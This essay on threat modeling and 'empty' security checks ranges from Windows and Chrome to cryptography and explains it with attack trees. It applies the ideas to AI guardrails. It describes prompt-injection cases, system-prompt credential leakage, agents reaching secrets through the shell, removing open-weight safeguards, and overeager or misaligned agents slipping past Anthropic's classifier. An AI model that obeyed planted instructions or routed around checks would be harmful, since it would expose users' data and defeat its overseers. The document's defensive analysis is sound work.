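# Safety checks that protect nothing because the attacker already has what they guard

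## What a threat model is, and how a check can guard something already lost

A safety check is a step its designer adds to keep something from someone. Examples include a password prompt and a filter that stops a chatbot from answering certain questions. Even an unbreakable check protects nothing if the attacker its designer had in mind already has what it guards. Such a check is empty, meaning that removing it would not help that attacker. People usually judge a check by how hard it is to break, which doesn't show whether it is empty.

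The mistake is old in computer security, and it now also appears around AI models: in the permission rules of systems that run commands on a user's computer, in filters on what a model may read or write, and in policies about which questions a model should refuse. A check that protects nothing wastes effort and gets in the way of honest users, and it can become security theater, which makes people feel safer without making them safer. Finding such a check starts with stating clearly what it protects, from whom, and what that person could already do before it was added.

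### The basic terms

That statement is a threat model. In W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for people who write web standards, an asset is something valuable, and an adversary is the source of a threat, whether or not a specific person is behind it. A hospital's patient records are an asset, and a clerk who wants to sell them is an adversary. A threat model for the hospital might be that the clerk wants all the patient records, has a login for his own ward's records, and cannot enter the server room.

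The middle part of that sentence matters most here. W3C asks modelers to describe the system, the people it affects, the threats and the responses, and to think through every goal an adversary might have. It has no separate step for listing what the adversary already holds, and modelers can't tell that a check protects nothing without that list. The records of the clerk's own ward are a conceded asset, meaning that the threat model gives them to him at the outset. An asset is also conceded if his other powers directly give it to him.

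In AI, the adversary can be a user, an outsider who plants text for a model to read, or the model itself. A guardrail is any check on what a model reads, says or does, such as a filter that scans a chatbot's replies for bomb-making instructions. The developer can train a guardrail into the model or place it around the model. An agent acts through tools as well as producing text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight, as a coding assistant does when it edits files and runs the tests. Its glossary defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. A student can therefore alter a copy on a rented machine without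 asking anybody.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads, to redirect the model. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the candidate for interview. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. They process it all as text and predict what comes next. So if an agent reads a stranger's text and can call tools, its designer's threat model should include the worst that the stranger could do with direct access to those tools.

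### Holding the asset, reaching it another way, or breaking the check

Suppose a landlord changes the lock on a storage room after the tenant has carried everything out. The tenant already has the contents, so the quality of the lock makes no difference.

The developer of an open-weight model is in nearly the same position as the landlord. The developer may have trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but anyone who downloads the files has the underlying ability and is free to retrain the model. Bengio and colleagues describe the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove. The refusal guards a conceded asset if the downloader knows how to retrain a model, but it still hinders one who doesn't, so the threat model has to record the adversary's skills too. They rate filtering the training data as the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release. That makes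 sense, because a downloader can't unlock an ability the model never learned.

In a different case, the attacker does not yet have the asset but can reach it through access the owner has already granted, by a route the check does not cover. A house guest with a key to the garage can enter the kitchen through an inner door, however good the front-door lock is. Coding agents often have such a route. The University of Vermont's guidance on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code describes two ways the agent can reach files, through its built-in tools for reading and editing and through a command line from which it can start other programs. Both give access to the same files, including secrets, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. If a rule forbids only the reading tool from opening a file of passwords, and the agent may run any command, it can still read the passwords through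 the command line.

A bicycle thief, by contrast, has to cut the lock before he has the bicycle. The lock may delay him only ten seconds, but that makes it a weak check rather than an empty one. Guardrails on a model that a company runs on its own servers are often of this kind, since the user has no copy of the model to alter. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted in its second key update that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The safeguards still stopped the other half, and the success rate of prompt-injection attacks had been falling as developers improved their training methods. An empty check can't be improved in this way, because the adversary never has to deal with it. An engineer who mistakes an empty check for a weak one can waste months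 strengthening it, while one who makes the opposite mistake may remove something that was slowing attackers down.

### The airtight hatchway

Security teams see this confusion in reports of attacks that require the access they are supposed to provide. Raymond Chen (2026) refutes one such report in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*. Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than thirty years, has used that title for many blog posts. It comes from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where a character locked in an airlock admits that his escape plan depended on already being on the other side of the door.

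The report sent to Microsoft claimed that an attacker could bypass security policies and turn off two security features by changing certain keys in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. The claim was true, but only an administrator can change those keys, and they exist to define the policy. Chen compares the complaint to calling a door lock insecure because the door opens from the inside. He also brings up the science-fiction hero who sneaks behind enemy lines to switch off the shields. The fault there lies with whatever should have kept the hero away from the switch, not with the shields. Chen had already written almost the same post (2024), about a setting that an administrator could change from 1 to 0, and such reports come in so often that he wrote the new one before he noticed the duplication.

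Chen (2013) describes an older case that involved a real bug. Someone found that creating a file with a particular name in a particular folder would make Windows fail the next time a certain operation ran, forcing a restart. Microsoft thanked the finder and agreed to fix the bug, but it was not a security vulnerability. Only administrators can write to that folder, and they can already shut the machine down, so the attack would give them no new powers.

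Reaching that verdict can take longer than the jokes suggest. Chen (2010) describes a report that looked easy to reject but occupied the security team for five days, because someone had to check every supported version of Windows for a real gain in privilege behind the confused claim. *Resolving security issues sometimes involves its own degree of managing people's egos* (Chen, 2019) recounts a case in which the team could neither find a way to carry out the attack without administrator rights nor rule one out, so it shipped a fix as a precaution. Whether an attacker already has the asset depends on the facts of the particular system, and people can get the answer wrong.

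### The same mistake from the defender's side

A defender who builds an empty check makes the same mistake as someone who files one of these reports. Both overlook what the attacker has at the start. The reporter assumes an attacker with administrator rights and announces that he can do what administrators do, while the defender builds a check to stop that same attacker from doing it.

Someone reported to Microsoft that a Windows function did not check whether one of its inputs was null (an address that points to nothing), so a program could crash by passing null to it. Chen (2014) replies that adding the check would accomplish little, because a caller could still pass some other invalid address. More importantly, anyone who can call the function is already running code and can crash the same program with a single line.

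A similar check is useful when the caller is outside the program being protected. Chen (2006), in *When you crash, make sure you crash in the right place*, considers a function in a service that a malicious caller uses from a separate program. Malformed input that crashes the service gives the caller a power he did not already have. Determining whether a check protects anything therefore requires knowing who can call it and what they can already do, as well as reading its code.

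Some customers ask Microsoft for a way to restrict what an administrator can do. Chen (2006), in *If you don't trust your administrators, you've already lost*, explains that an administrator whose access to a file has been revoked can take ownership of the file and read it anyway. He advises leaving employees as ordinary users and delegating only the permissions their jobs need. The security company 0patch applied the same reasoning to its Windows software. It protects the program against tampering by ordinary users but not by administrators, who could always subvert any protection it added.

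Such measures can still help prevent accidents. Windows makes some registry keys read-only even to administrators, and in an April 2024 post Chen compares this restriction to a cover over the emergency switch in a control room. Anyone in the room can lift the cover, but it helps keep people from pulling the switch by mistake.

### What Microsoft and the Chrome team decline to defend

Microsoft makes these judgments more predictable by drawing the line between inside and outside in advance, in its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in May 2026. The document defines a security boundary as a separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. Microsoft intends to fix breaches of the boundaries it has named if they are severe enough. One of these boundaries surrounds the kernel, the core of the operating system, and keeps ordinary programs out.

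Microsoft lists the step from administrator to kernel among its "non-boundaries". Its reason is the one that recurs in Chen's posts, that administrators control the security of the device. They can disable security features or uninstall updates, which would make any isolation of the kernel ineffective. A component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft has named it as one. User Account Control, the prompt that asks for approval before a system-wide change, is not a boundary. Microsoft classifies it as defense in depth, and by default issues no security update when somebody finds a way around it.

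An attacker with administrator rights still does not have everything. For example, Microsoft promises to fix flaws in a feature that stops such an attacker from exporting certain cryptographic keys in readable form. That check protects something, although many other checks on the same attacker would not. A threat model therefore has to specify which assets the attacker is assumed to have already, because calling the attacker an "administrator" does not settle this.

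Gabriel Landau of the security company Elastic thinks Microsoft concedes too much. In *Forget vulnerable drivers*, he points out that Microsoft limits which code administrators may load into the kernel and blocks drivers with known flaws, yet declined to patch other flaws that gave administrators the same access. He argues that malware in the kernel can blind or shut down security software by means that ordinary programs normally lack. He admits that defending the kernel against administrators would be an endless arms race, but he seems to be right that kernel access adds to what an administrator can do. If so, the protection is weak but still guards something. Microsoft's list of non-boundaries shows what it will repair, not whether the attacker has anything left to gain.

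Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* excludes from its threat model anyone who has managed to log in as the user or can run software with the user's privileges. Such a person can replace the browser's program files, change its configuration and read all the user's data, and no application could offer a serious guarantee against that. Malware from a remote attacker is also excluded once it runs as the user.

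One of the most common reports browser developers receive is that the browser's own developer tools can reveal a password hidden by dots on a login page. The developers answer that the dots are meant to stop people from reading the password over the user's shoulder. They work for that purpose, but they can't protect the password from someone who controls the machine. For lost laptops and shared computers, the developers recommend disk encryption, a screen lock and separate accounts, which all act before an intruder can use the browser as if they were its owner.

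Chromium's developers reason in the same way about the AI features in Chrome. They write that the guardrails on those features "do not form a security boundary", so a user who types a prompt and gets an inappropriate answer has not found a vulnerability. They do want to hear about web pages with planted instructions that make the AI leak information or take actions the user did not intend, because a page's author does not already have that power over the browser. They see no new attack in a page that merely induces the AI to produce a link, even one that would leak information if the user followed it, because web pages can already supply links.

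## Writing down what the check protects, from whom, and what that adversary can already do

An auditor can write the threat model for a single check as one sentence: "This check stops adversary X, who can already do K, from getting A, which would cause harm H." A designer can usually name X and H, because worry about them led to the check, but K is easier to forget.

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each customer's messages. The chatbot needs to look up orders, so the developer put the order database's password in the prompt and added a line telling the model never to reveal its instructions. The developer might say this line stops hackers from getting the prompt, which would be a security breach. That answer omits K, what the attacker can already do, and is vague about the other three parts. A usable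 version would be: "The secrecy line stops a customer, who can send the chatbot any message and read every reply, from getting the database password, which would let him copy other customers' names and addresses."

### The adversary and his powers

The auditor should be able to describe X's place in the system, since X's powers depend on it. A customer can type messages and read the answers. An outsider might hide instructions in a product review that the chatbot reads while serving someone else. He can't see the reply, so he has to get the chatbot to send the password somewhere he can read it. A line telling the chatbot not to reveal its instructions to customers may do little against that. If X is the model itself, it has had the password from the start, because the developer put it in the prompt.

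For coding agents, the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, an open community that publishes software security guidance, helps with both X and K. It lists the places where hostile text can reach an agent, including bug reports, error logs, web pages, descriptions of outside tools and the files that hold the agent's standing instructions. An auditor still has to work out who can write in each place. Anyone with an account can usually file a bug report on a public project, while changing the instruction file normally requires the project owners' approval. If a stranger's text can take over the agent, K also has to include the agent's own powers. The cheat sheet warns that an agent with a developer's full permissions can do as much damage as that developer's compromised computer.

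What the adversary can already do (K) has to be enough to threaten what the check protects (A), without already including it. For example, a check that stops a chatbot from revealing a password in its prompt is unnecessary if the customer can't talk to the chatbot, and useless if the customer can already read the whole prompt.

The current edition of OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), published in August, helps show which of these describes the shop's customer. The entry that used to cover leaked system prompts is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and covers everything the model receives that the user is not supposed to see, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the new edition, quotes OWASP's advice to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable" and to treat nothing in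 it as secret.

A developer who follows that advice has to write that the secrecy line stops a customer who can read the prompt from getting a password that is in the prompt. Writing this makes it obvious that the check protects nothing. The developer could object that most customers would never be able to read the prompt. In that case the line is a weak check, which might be enough against idle curiosity but is a poor defense against the person in the sentence, who wants to copy a customer database and can keep trying.

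### Information, ability, action or saved time

The choice of A determines what counts as losing it. The password is information, so once the customer has copied it the shop can't get it back, although it can change the password. A thief wants the ability the password gives him, in this case to log in to the database from his own computer without going through the chatbot. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the previous version of the entry, describes this case, in which an attacker takes a tool's credentials from a prompt and uses them for other purposes.

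What a check protects can also be an action, such as canceling a stranger's order. The customer may not need the password if he can talk the chatbot into canceling the order. An auditor who wrote down only "the password" would miss that the shop could lose the order while the password stayed secret.

The hardest asset to pin down is the time an attacker would save by getting past the check. Suppose the prompt also contains the shop's rules for granting refunds. The 2025 entry says attackers can almost certainly work out many such rules by sending messages and watching the replies, so hiding the wording only makes them spend longer. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, an explanation of the 2026 entry by the training company SecureFlag, gives the example of an attacker who extracts the list of tools a model can call. He has no credential and has not bypassed any policy, but he now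 knows which tools to aim at and what inputs they take. When A is time, the sentence needs an amount, such as "delays him by about a day", because someone could check that claim, while "slows him down" is true of almost anything.

H keeps the auditor from defending an asset whose loss would not matter. SecureFlag rates exposure of a chatbot's hidden text as informational when the text holds no secrets or security logic, and as critical when it contains credentials or when the application relies on its secrecy to decide who may do what.

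### After the password moves out

OWASP advises developers to keep credentials in systems that the model does not access directly. In the shop, a separate order service could hold the password, and the chatbot would send it requests such as "show order 1182". The sentence for the secrecy line would then read: "The line stops a customer, who can send any message and work out most of the rules, from getting the exact wording of the prompt, which would cause..." The sentence is hard to finish because little harm remains. A competitor might copy the wording, or an attacker might save an afternoon's work. The developer may want to keep the line for those reasons, but it would no longer help protect customers' addresses.

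Moving the password alone does not protect the addresses. If the order service answers every request from the chatbot, a customer can get a stranger's address by persuading the chatbot to request order 1183, without seeing the password. The service needs its own check: "The order service stops a customer, who can make the chatbot send any request, from reading other accounts' orders and learning the names and addresses in them." It enforces this by comparing the order's owner with the account logged in to the shop's website, and it ignores any claim in the conversation about who the customer is.

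Under this K, the customer completely controls the chatbot but still cannot get the addresses. The 2025 entry likewise places the fundamental risk in applications that leave authorization to the model, rather than in the disclosure of the prompt. When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition, Steve Wilson, the list's founder, recommended assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and placing enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

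### Two published threat models

Developers of AI agents have begun to publish threat models, and two from 2026 cover different parts of the sentence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature of its coding agent that uses a second model, a classifier, to approve or block actions in place of the user. Anthropic built the feature because users approved 93% of the requests they saw, and many had stopped paying close attention.

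Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the task but goes further than the user would allow, for example by using a credential it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared resource that it took for a test copy. Prompt injection can redirect an agent toward an attacker's goal. Finally, the model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see this in practice.

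Most items on the list are answers for X. Anthropic does not give a separate K for each, but some of its design choices imply one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because an agent could write a persuasive excuse for a bad action. It doesn't receive tool results either, because planted instructions arrive in them. An auditor could therefore write: "The classifier stops an agent, which can argue for any action, from taking one the user did not authorize, which could destroy work or expose secrets."

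*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) presents a defense called risk-aware causal gating, which hides dangerous tools from an agent until the task requires them and someone has authorized their use. Each tool has a set of preconditions R and a set of required authorizations α. A risky tool can become available only when s, the set of facts established so far, contains both sets (R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s) and the tool lies on a shortest or safest path to the user's goal. For example, an agent asked to summarize an email would not see the tool for sending one.

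Their threat model is a table of what the attacker can and cannot do, what the defender controls, and what the defense does and does not prevent. The comparison below leaves out what the defender controls.

| Part of the threat model | Anthropic | Iyer and Babu |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Overeager agent, mistaken agent, outsider who plants text, misaligned model | Outsider who plants text in emails, files or pages |
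| What he can do | Partly implied by the design | Plant instructions, try to trigger risky actions, exploit any tool the agent can currently see |
| What he cannot do | No list | Change the user's goal, the system prompt or the tool descriptions; call tools himself; forge an authorization; get around the gate |
| Asset | Any dangerous action the user did not authorize | Use of risky tools that are still hidden |
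| What the defense leaves open | Some dangerous actions, at measured rates | Misuse of a tool after authorization, bad inputs to an authorized tool, wrong risk labels, errors with low-risk tools |

The row on what the attacker cannot do is the most useful for an auditor because it shows where the defense would protect nothing. In tests with simulated tools, gating eliminated the risky calls that planted instructions were meant to trigger, and the pattern held across seven commercially hosted models. When Iyer and Babu let the attacker forge an authorization in the planted text, the defense failed. They therefore require authorizations to come only from trusted sources, such as user confirmation, and never from the content of an email or web page.

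The shop's order service depends on the same condition. If a customer could type "I am the owner of order 1183" and the chatbot could pass that on as proof of identity, he could authorize himself. The service's comparison would then protect nothing, even though it would still run every time.

Anthropic's list is broader and would remind an auditor of dangers that don't involve an outside attacker. Iyer and Babu's is narrower but easier to prove wrong. Their form is better for auditing one check, and Anthropic's four reasons are a good source of names to put in it.

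### An adversary who gets weaker before the test

A completed sentence can still mislead if X and K change between arguing for a check and testing it. This happened in image recognition research in the 2010s. Researchers had found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a model mislabel it. Dozens of papers then proposed defenses, many citing security as the reason.

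Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that research on adversarial examples studied "toy games". The attacker in the tests typically received a picture he had not chosen and could change it only slightly. Real attackers seldom face those limits. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognizes the broadcast, but his viewers want him to succeed and will accept a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. A defense against slight changes could pass all its tests and still fail to stop him.

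Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they have to preserve. The most constrained attackers must alter an input so that nobody can tell it from the original. A pirate only has to keep the content recognizable. Other attackers can supply any input that doesn't look suspicious, or any input that carries a required payload, and some face no limits at all. The paper asks anyone who studies a set of these rules for security reasons to give at least one realistic case in which an attacker would have to follow them.

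Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Some defenses looked for statistical traces that known attacks leave behind, which works if the attacker must choose a method before the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these detectors. Gilmer's group thought that stating the rules more clearly might have avoided this cycle. Their criticism is eight years old and does not describe all current work. Iyer and Babu's table supplies much of what Gilmer's group wanted, and the forged-authorization test goes further by breaking the rule that matters most.

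The gap remains, however. In Anthropic's tests, its classifier let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. With only 52 cases, the true rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Neither set consists of attacks by someone who studies the classifier and picks actions it will accept. Anthropic says it tuned the classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes, and argues that blocking a dangerous action works whatever caused it. That is reasonable when the action looks the same in each case, but an adversary has a reason to make it look different. These figures should therefore not be used as evidence of how well the classifier protects against an attacker or a misaligned model.

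### An asset too vague to lose

If the shop's developer writes that the secrecy line protects "the security of the chatbot", it is unclear what would count as a breach. A customer could obtain the password, and the developer could still say that the chatbot had remained secure. The same vagueness appears in other fields. *Considering ethical issues in evaluation studies on remote patient monitoring*, a review of studies on tools that follow cancer and heart patients at home, found little or no information about privacy and security measures in 82.6% of the studies. Some described their tools only as "secure".

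A measurable definition can fail too, if it measures the wrong thing. The developer might define the prompt as safe whenever the chatbot refuses to repeat it word for word. The chatbot could then pass every test and still give out the password in a French translation. Herley (2016) makes this point about passwords in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. If "more secure" means "takes more guesses to crack", a longer password is more secure by definition, but that doesn't show that its owner will suffer fewer break-ins. The protected asset A should be something whose loss the owner would notice and mind.

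### No observation that would count against the check

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains why useless measures tend to survive. People can see that a system is insecure when an attack succeeds, but they can never see that it is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. This makes it impossible to refute a claim that a measure is necessary, since a critic would have to show that some system is secure without it. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even that does not prove the usual password advice wrong.

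If the only claim for a measure is that it improves security, no result can count against it. If people who use it fare no better than people who don't, its defenders can reply that it is a backup that matters only when the main defense fails, that attackers have found an easier route for now, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data. Any of these may be true. But people can then keep adding measures for new threats without ever having grounds to remove one. Herley calculates that following standard advice for 100 accounts, with a different random password for each, would mean memorizing the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

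One part of the argument bears directly on K, because a mistake about what an attacker can do may never surface, whereas a mistake about what he cannot do comes to light when he does it. If the shop's developer wrongly believes that no customer can get past the secrecy line, he will find out when the first prompt leaks. But if he wrongly believes that customers would steal the password without the line, he won't find out while the line stays in place. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. That works well for the claim that a check is sufficient, but it doesn't help the developer find out that a check was never needed.

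OWASP's latest ranking has a similar problem. Invicti reports that practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but ranking by a collection of 7,714 real incidents would have dropped it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to good defenses and kept prompt injection in first place. That explanation may well be right, but a high count would also have justified first place, so the count could hardly have changed OWASP's decision. Comparing applications with and without those defenses would be more informative.

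Even a simple check can be hard to judge without such a comparison. Herley's slides *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) describe an argument about the dots that hide a password as it is typed. In June 2009 the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with a proposal to remove them, and a week later wrote that he had probably been wrong.

Herley proposes stating when a measure should make a visible difference, so that finding none would refute the claim. For the secrecy line, the developer could replace the real password with a fake one and write: "If testers using known tricks get the password as often with the line as without it, the line does not protect the password from those tricks." This is narrower than a claim about all possible customers, but it gives the developer a result that would justify removing the line.

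## Testing whether the adversary already has the asset

The shop developer's experiment with a fake password is a deletion test, which compares the chatbot with its secrecy line to the same chatbot without it. This is the most laborious way to find a check that protects nothing, because somebody has to build a copy of the system and attack it. An auditor can often get the answer without building anything, by looking for the asset in the list of what the adversary can already do. If it isn't there, the next easiest step is to work out what else the listed powers give the adversary.

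### Reading the list and following it through

An auditor who has written the threat model as a sentence, as with the chatbot's secrecy line, can read K, the list of the adversary's powers, in a minute. But the asset is easy to miss when it appears in K under a different description. A designer might write that a check protects "the customer database" and, a line later, that the adversary can open the support team's shared folder, which holds last month's backup of the database. Listing every copy of the asset before reading K helps the auditor spot it.

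The auditor adds to K whatever the adversary could easily do with it, then repeats this with the longer list until nothing new appears. If the asset turns up on the list, the adversary already has it under the threat model. Public-key encryption gives a one-step example. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) point out in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* that an adversary who knows the public key can therefore encrypt any message he likes. A check meant to stop him from obtaining encryptions of messages he chooses would protect nothing.

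Longer chains are harder to see. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) use a program to trace them through computer networks. They describe each attack by the conditions it needs and the conditions it creates, so the result of one attack can make the next possible. In their example, an intruder who controls his own computer wants control of a machine that runs a database. In one path, he first takes over a neighboring machine through a bug in its remote-login service. From there, he uses a weakness in the database machine's file-transfer service to make that machine trust logins from elsewhere. He then logs in as an ordinary user without a password and gains full control through a bug in another program. A password prompt on the database machine would not stop him, because he makes the machine trust him first.

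If the threat model assumes the intruder has working attacks on all the bugs, he already has the database, and it is a conceded asset. If he still has to find or build those attacks, he only has a way to get the database, and the auditor needs to know how difficult that would be.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) divides attacks on systems built around language models in a similar way. Each attack path consists of preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, followed by the attack itself, such as submitting a malicious query. The defender attaches each defense to a specific precondition or attack step. One example needs two preconditions, a model trained on sensitive health records and exposed access to that model. An auditor can cross out every precondition that K already grants, and any defense attached only to those protects nothing. If the adversary is a hospital employee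 with an account on the model, a check that keeps outsiders away from it does not stop him.

### The cheapest route with and without the check

When the asset does not turn up in K or in what follows from it, the auditor deletes the check, on paper or in a test system, and sees whether the adversary's position improves. A simple measure of the improvement is:

value of a check = cost of the adversary's cheapest route with the check − cost of his cheapest route without it

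The auditor can measure effort in money, hours or attempts, as long as the unit stays the same throughout. The same kind of subtraction gives uplift, which is how much a model's help adds to what a person could achieve without it.

Suppose a customer of the shop can get other customers' addresses in two ways. Coaxing the database password out of the chatbot takes about 5 hours, and talking the chatbot into looking up strangers' orders takes about 8. The developer then moves the password out of the prompt, and getting it now takes 500 hours, a hundred times longer. The customer switches to looking up orders, so moving the password delays him by only 3 hours. If looking up orders had also taken 5 hours, moving the password would not have delayed him at all.

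More generally, if a check raises the effort one route takes from a to a′, and the easiest route it does not affect takes b, the value of the check is min(a′, b) − min(a, b). Once a′ is higher than b, making the check stronger adds nothing. The developer could raise the password route from 500 hours to 5,000 and the value would still be 3 hours. People who judge a check by how hard it is to break are looking at a′, but b usually limits its value.

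Most systems have more than two routes, and an attack tree is a way to keep track of them. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. In his example, a burglar can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting it open or learning the combination, which he can either find written down or get from the owner. If the attacker needs only one of the branches at a node (an OR node), the cost is that of the cheapest branch, and if he needs all of them (an AND node), it is their sum. To eavesdrop on the combination, for example, a burglar has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it. Calculating the cost of each node from the bottom up gives the cost of the cheapest attack on the safe.

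Schneier uses the tree to test a countermeasure. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the price of the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest such attack would then cost $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten him instead. By the formula above, the higher pay is therefore worth $40,000, although it makes the bribe $60,000 more expensive.

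Schneier's other example is the email encryption program PGP. People argued about whether to use keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits, although an attacker could much more easily install software that records the victim's typing. He compares the longer key to a huge stake in the ground that the defender hopes the enemy will run into. Without any encryption, however, anyone who intercepted a message could read it. The deletion test can therefore give zero for the extra 1,024 bits and a large value for the whole key, so an auditor should note which was deleted.

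In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes*, Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) add up the monetary costs of an attacker's steps, but for skill they take the highest level any step requires, since somebody who can manage the hardest step can manage the rest. A check that adds an easy step to a difficult attack may therefore take the attacker another afternoon without stopping anyone who could already carry out the attack.

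*MATRA* (2026) describes a way to build such trees for AI agents, with the agent OpenClaw as its case study. The practitioner starts with a harmful outcome and splits it into things the attacker would have to achieve. For each of these, the practitioner picks techniques from published lists, including OWASP's, and looks for places where they could work in the particular system, such as a support email that the agent reads. The practitioner also identifies the existing security controls, which are the checks an auditor can try deleting.

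A check can have a value of zero without being empty. When the adversary already holds the asset, his fastest route takes no time with or without the check. In the version of the shop where both routes take 5 hours, he still needs 5 hours to get the addresses. Moving the password fails to help only because the other route is just as fast, and it could help if the developer also did something about that route.

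### Why one check at a time is not enough

The developer can close the order route with the order service's owner comparison. Suppose this also raises the time that route takes from 5 hours to 500.

| Checks in place | Password route | Order route | Cheapest route | Gain over no checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Password moved out | 500 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Owner comparison | 5 | 500 | 5 | 0 |
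| Both | 500 | 500 | 500 | 495 |

An auditor who considered each measure alone would reject both and give up 495 hours of protection. If both were already in place, removing either would cut the attacker's work from 500 hours to 5, so each would appear to be worth 495 hours. But the pair is also worth 495 hours. The value of a check depends on which other checks are in place, so an auditor can't add up the values of single checks to get the value of a system.

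Deletion tests can also mislead in the opposite direction, making useful checks look useless, when two checks cover the same route. Suppose two filters catch the same trick, and either one is enough to raise the time needed for the only route from 5 hours to 500. An auditor who deletes either filter alone will see no change, because the other still works. Somebody might then remove both, and the route would take only 5 hours. The result of deleting one check is valid only while the rest of the system stays the same.

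Copae and colleagues study such combinations with attack-defense trees, which add the defender's measures to an attack tree, along with any steps the attacker can take to disable them. In one example, the attacker has routes that cost 10 and 20. Either of two defenses alone leaves his cost at 10, but both together force him to take an extra step and raise his cost to 15. The defenses cost 5 and 10, so a defender with a budget of 10 can afford only one of them, which won't raise the attacker's cost.

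Copae and colleagues also work out the defender's best choice at each level of spending in a larger case, where a thief tries to steal someone's money through a cash machine or online banking. With no defenses, the theft costs the thief 90, in arbitrary units. Covering the keypad costs the defender 30 and raises the thief's cost to 150. Adding confirmation by text message raises the defender's total to 50 and the thief's to 165. A strong password is never part of the best choice, which they take as a sign that the defender should not bother with one.

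That calculation counted phishing twice, once for the username and once for the password, although a single phishing attack can get both. Counting it once lowered the cost of the undefended theft from 90 to 80, and the cost of the cheapest useful defense from 30 to 20. So an auditor who overlooks that one action serves two purposes can recommend the wrong check.

The number of combinations doubles with each check, so ten checks give 1,024. Jha and colleagues call a group of attacks a critical set if making all of them impossible leaves the intruder with no path to his goal. A program can test a proposed group quickly by removing its attacks from the graph and looking for a remaining path, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the smallest critical set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case, but Jha and colleagues give a fast method that comes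 reasonably close to the smallest. Graph size matters in practice, since adding two machines and four kinds of attack to their small network produced a graph with 68,364 connections.

An auditor with a long list of checks on an asset can save work by first testing what happens when all of them are removed at once. If the adversary needs just as much effort as before, no smaller group of the checks was adding to that effort either, provided that none of the checks makes some attack easier. If the adversary needs less effort, the auditor can put the checks back in groups to find out which ones matter.

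These results also depend on the choice of asset. In the example network, fixing the bug in the remote-login service does not stop the intruder from taking control of the database machine, because he has other ways to do it. But all of those ways set off the network's intrusion alarm. The fix is therefore useless if the asset is control of the machine, but very useful if the asset is undetected control.

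### Trivial wins in cryptography

Before cryptographers try to prove that a scheme is secure, they check whether the adversary already has what the scheme is meant to protect. They usually define security as a game. The adversary submits two messages, and a tester picks one at random, encrypts it, and returns the result, called the challenge ciphertext. The adversary then guesses which message was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance.

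In the strongest common version, security against chosen-ciphertext attack, the adversary can also ask the tester to decrypt ciphertexts. LibreTexts' *Defining CCA Security* explains that a real system might leak almost any information about what it decrypts, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance, so the definition covers the worst case by giving the adversary the entire decrypted text.

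If the adversary could ask the tester to decrypt the challenge ciphertext, he would win against every scheme, and no scheme could meet the definition. Cryptographers therefore exclude this trivial win by having the tester refuse to decrypt that one ciphertext.

In a chosen-ciphertext test, the tester decrypts anything the adversary submits except the challenge, which is the encrypted secret message. In CBC mode, a method that encrypts a message as a chain of blocks, an adversary can cut the last block off the challenge and submit the rest. Because this is a different ciphertext, the tester decrypts it, and the adversary reads the beginning of the secret message. LibreTexts treats this as a real failure of CBC mode. An auditor should be just as strict about what a threat model assumes the adversary already has. A customer who can see his own orders has been given only those orders, so a check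 on other people's orders still protects something.

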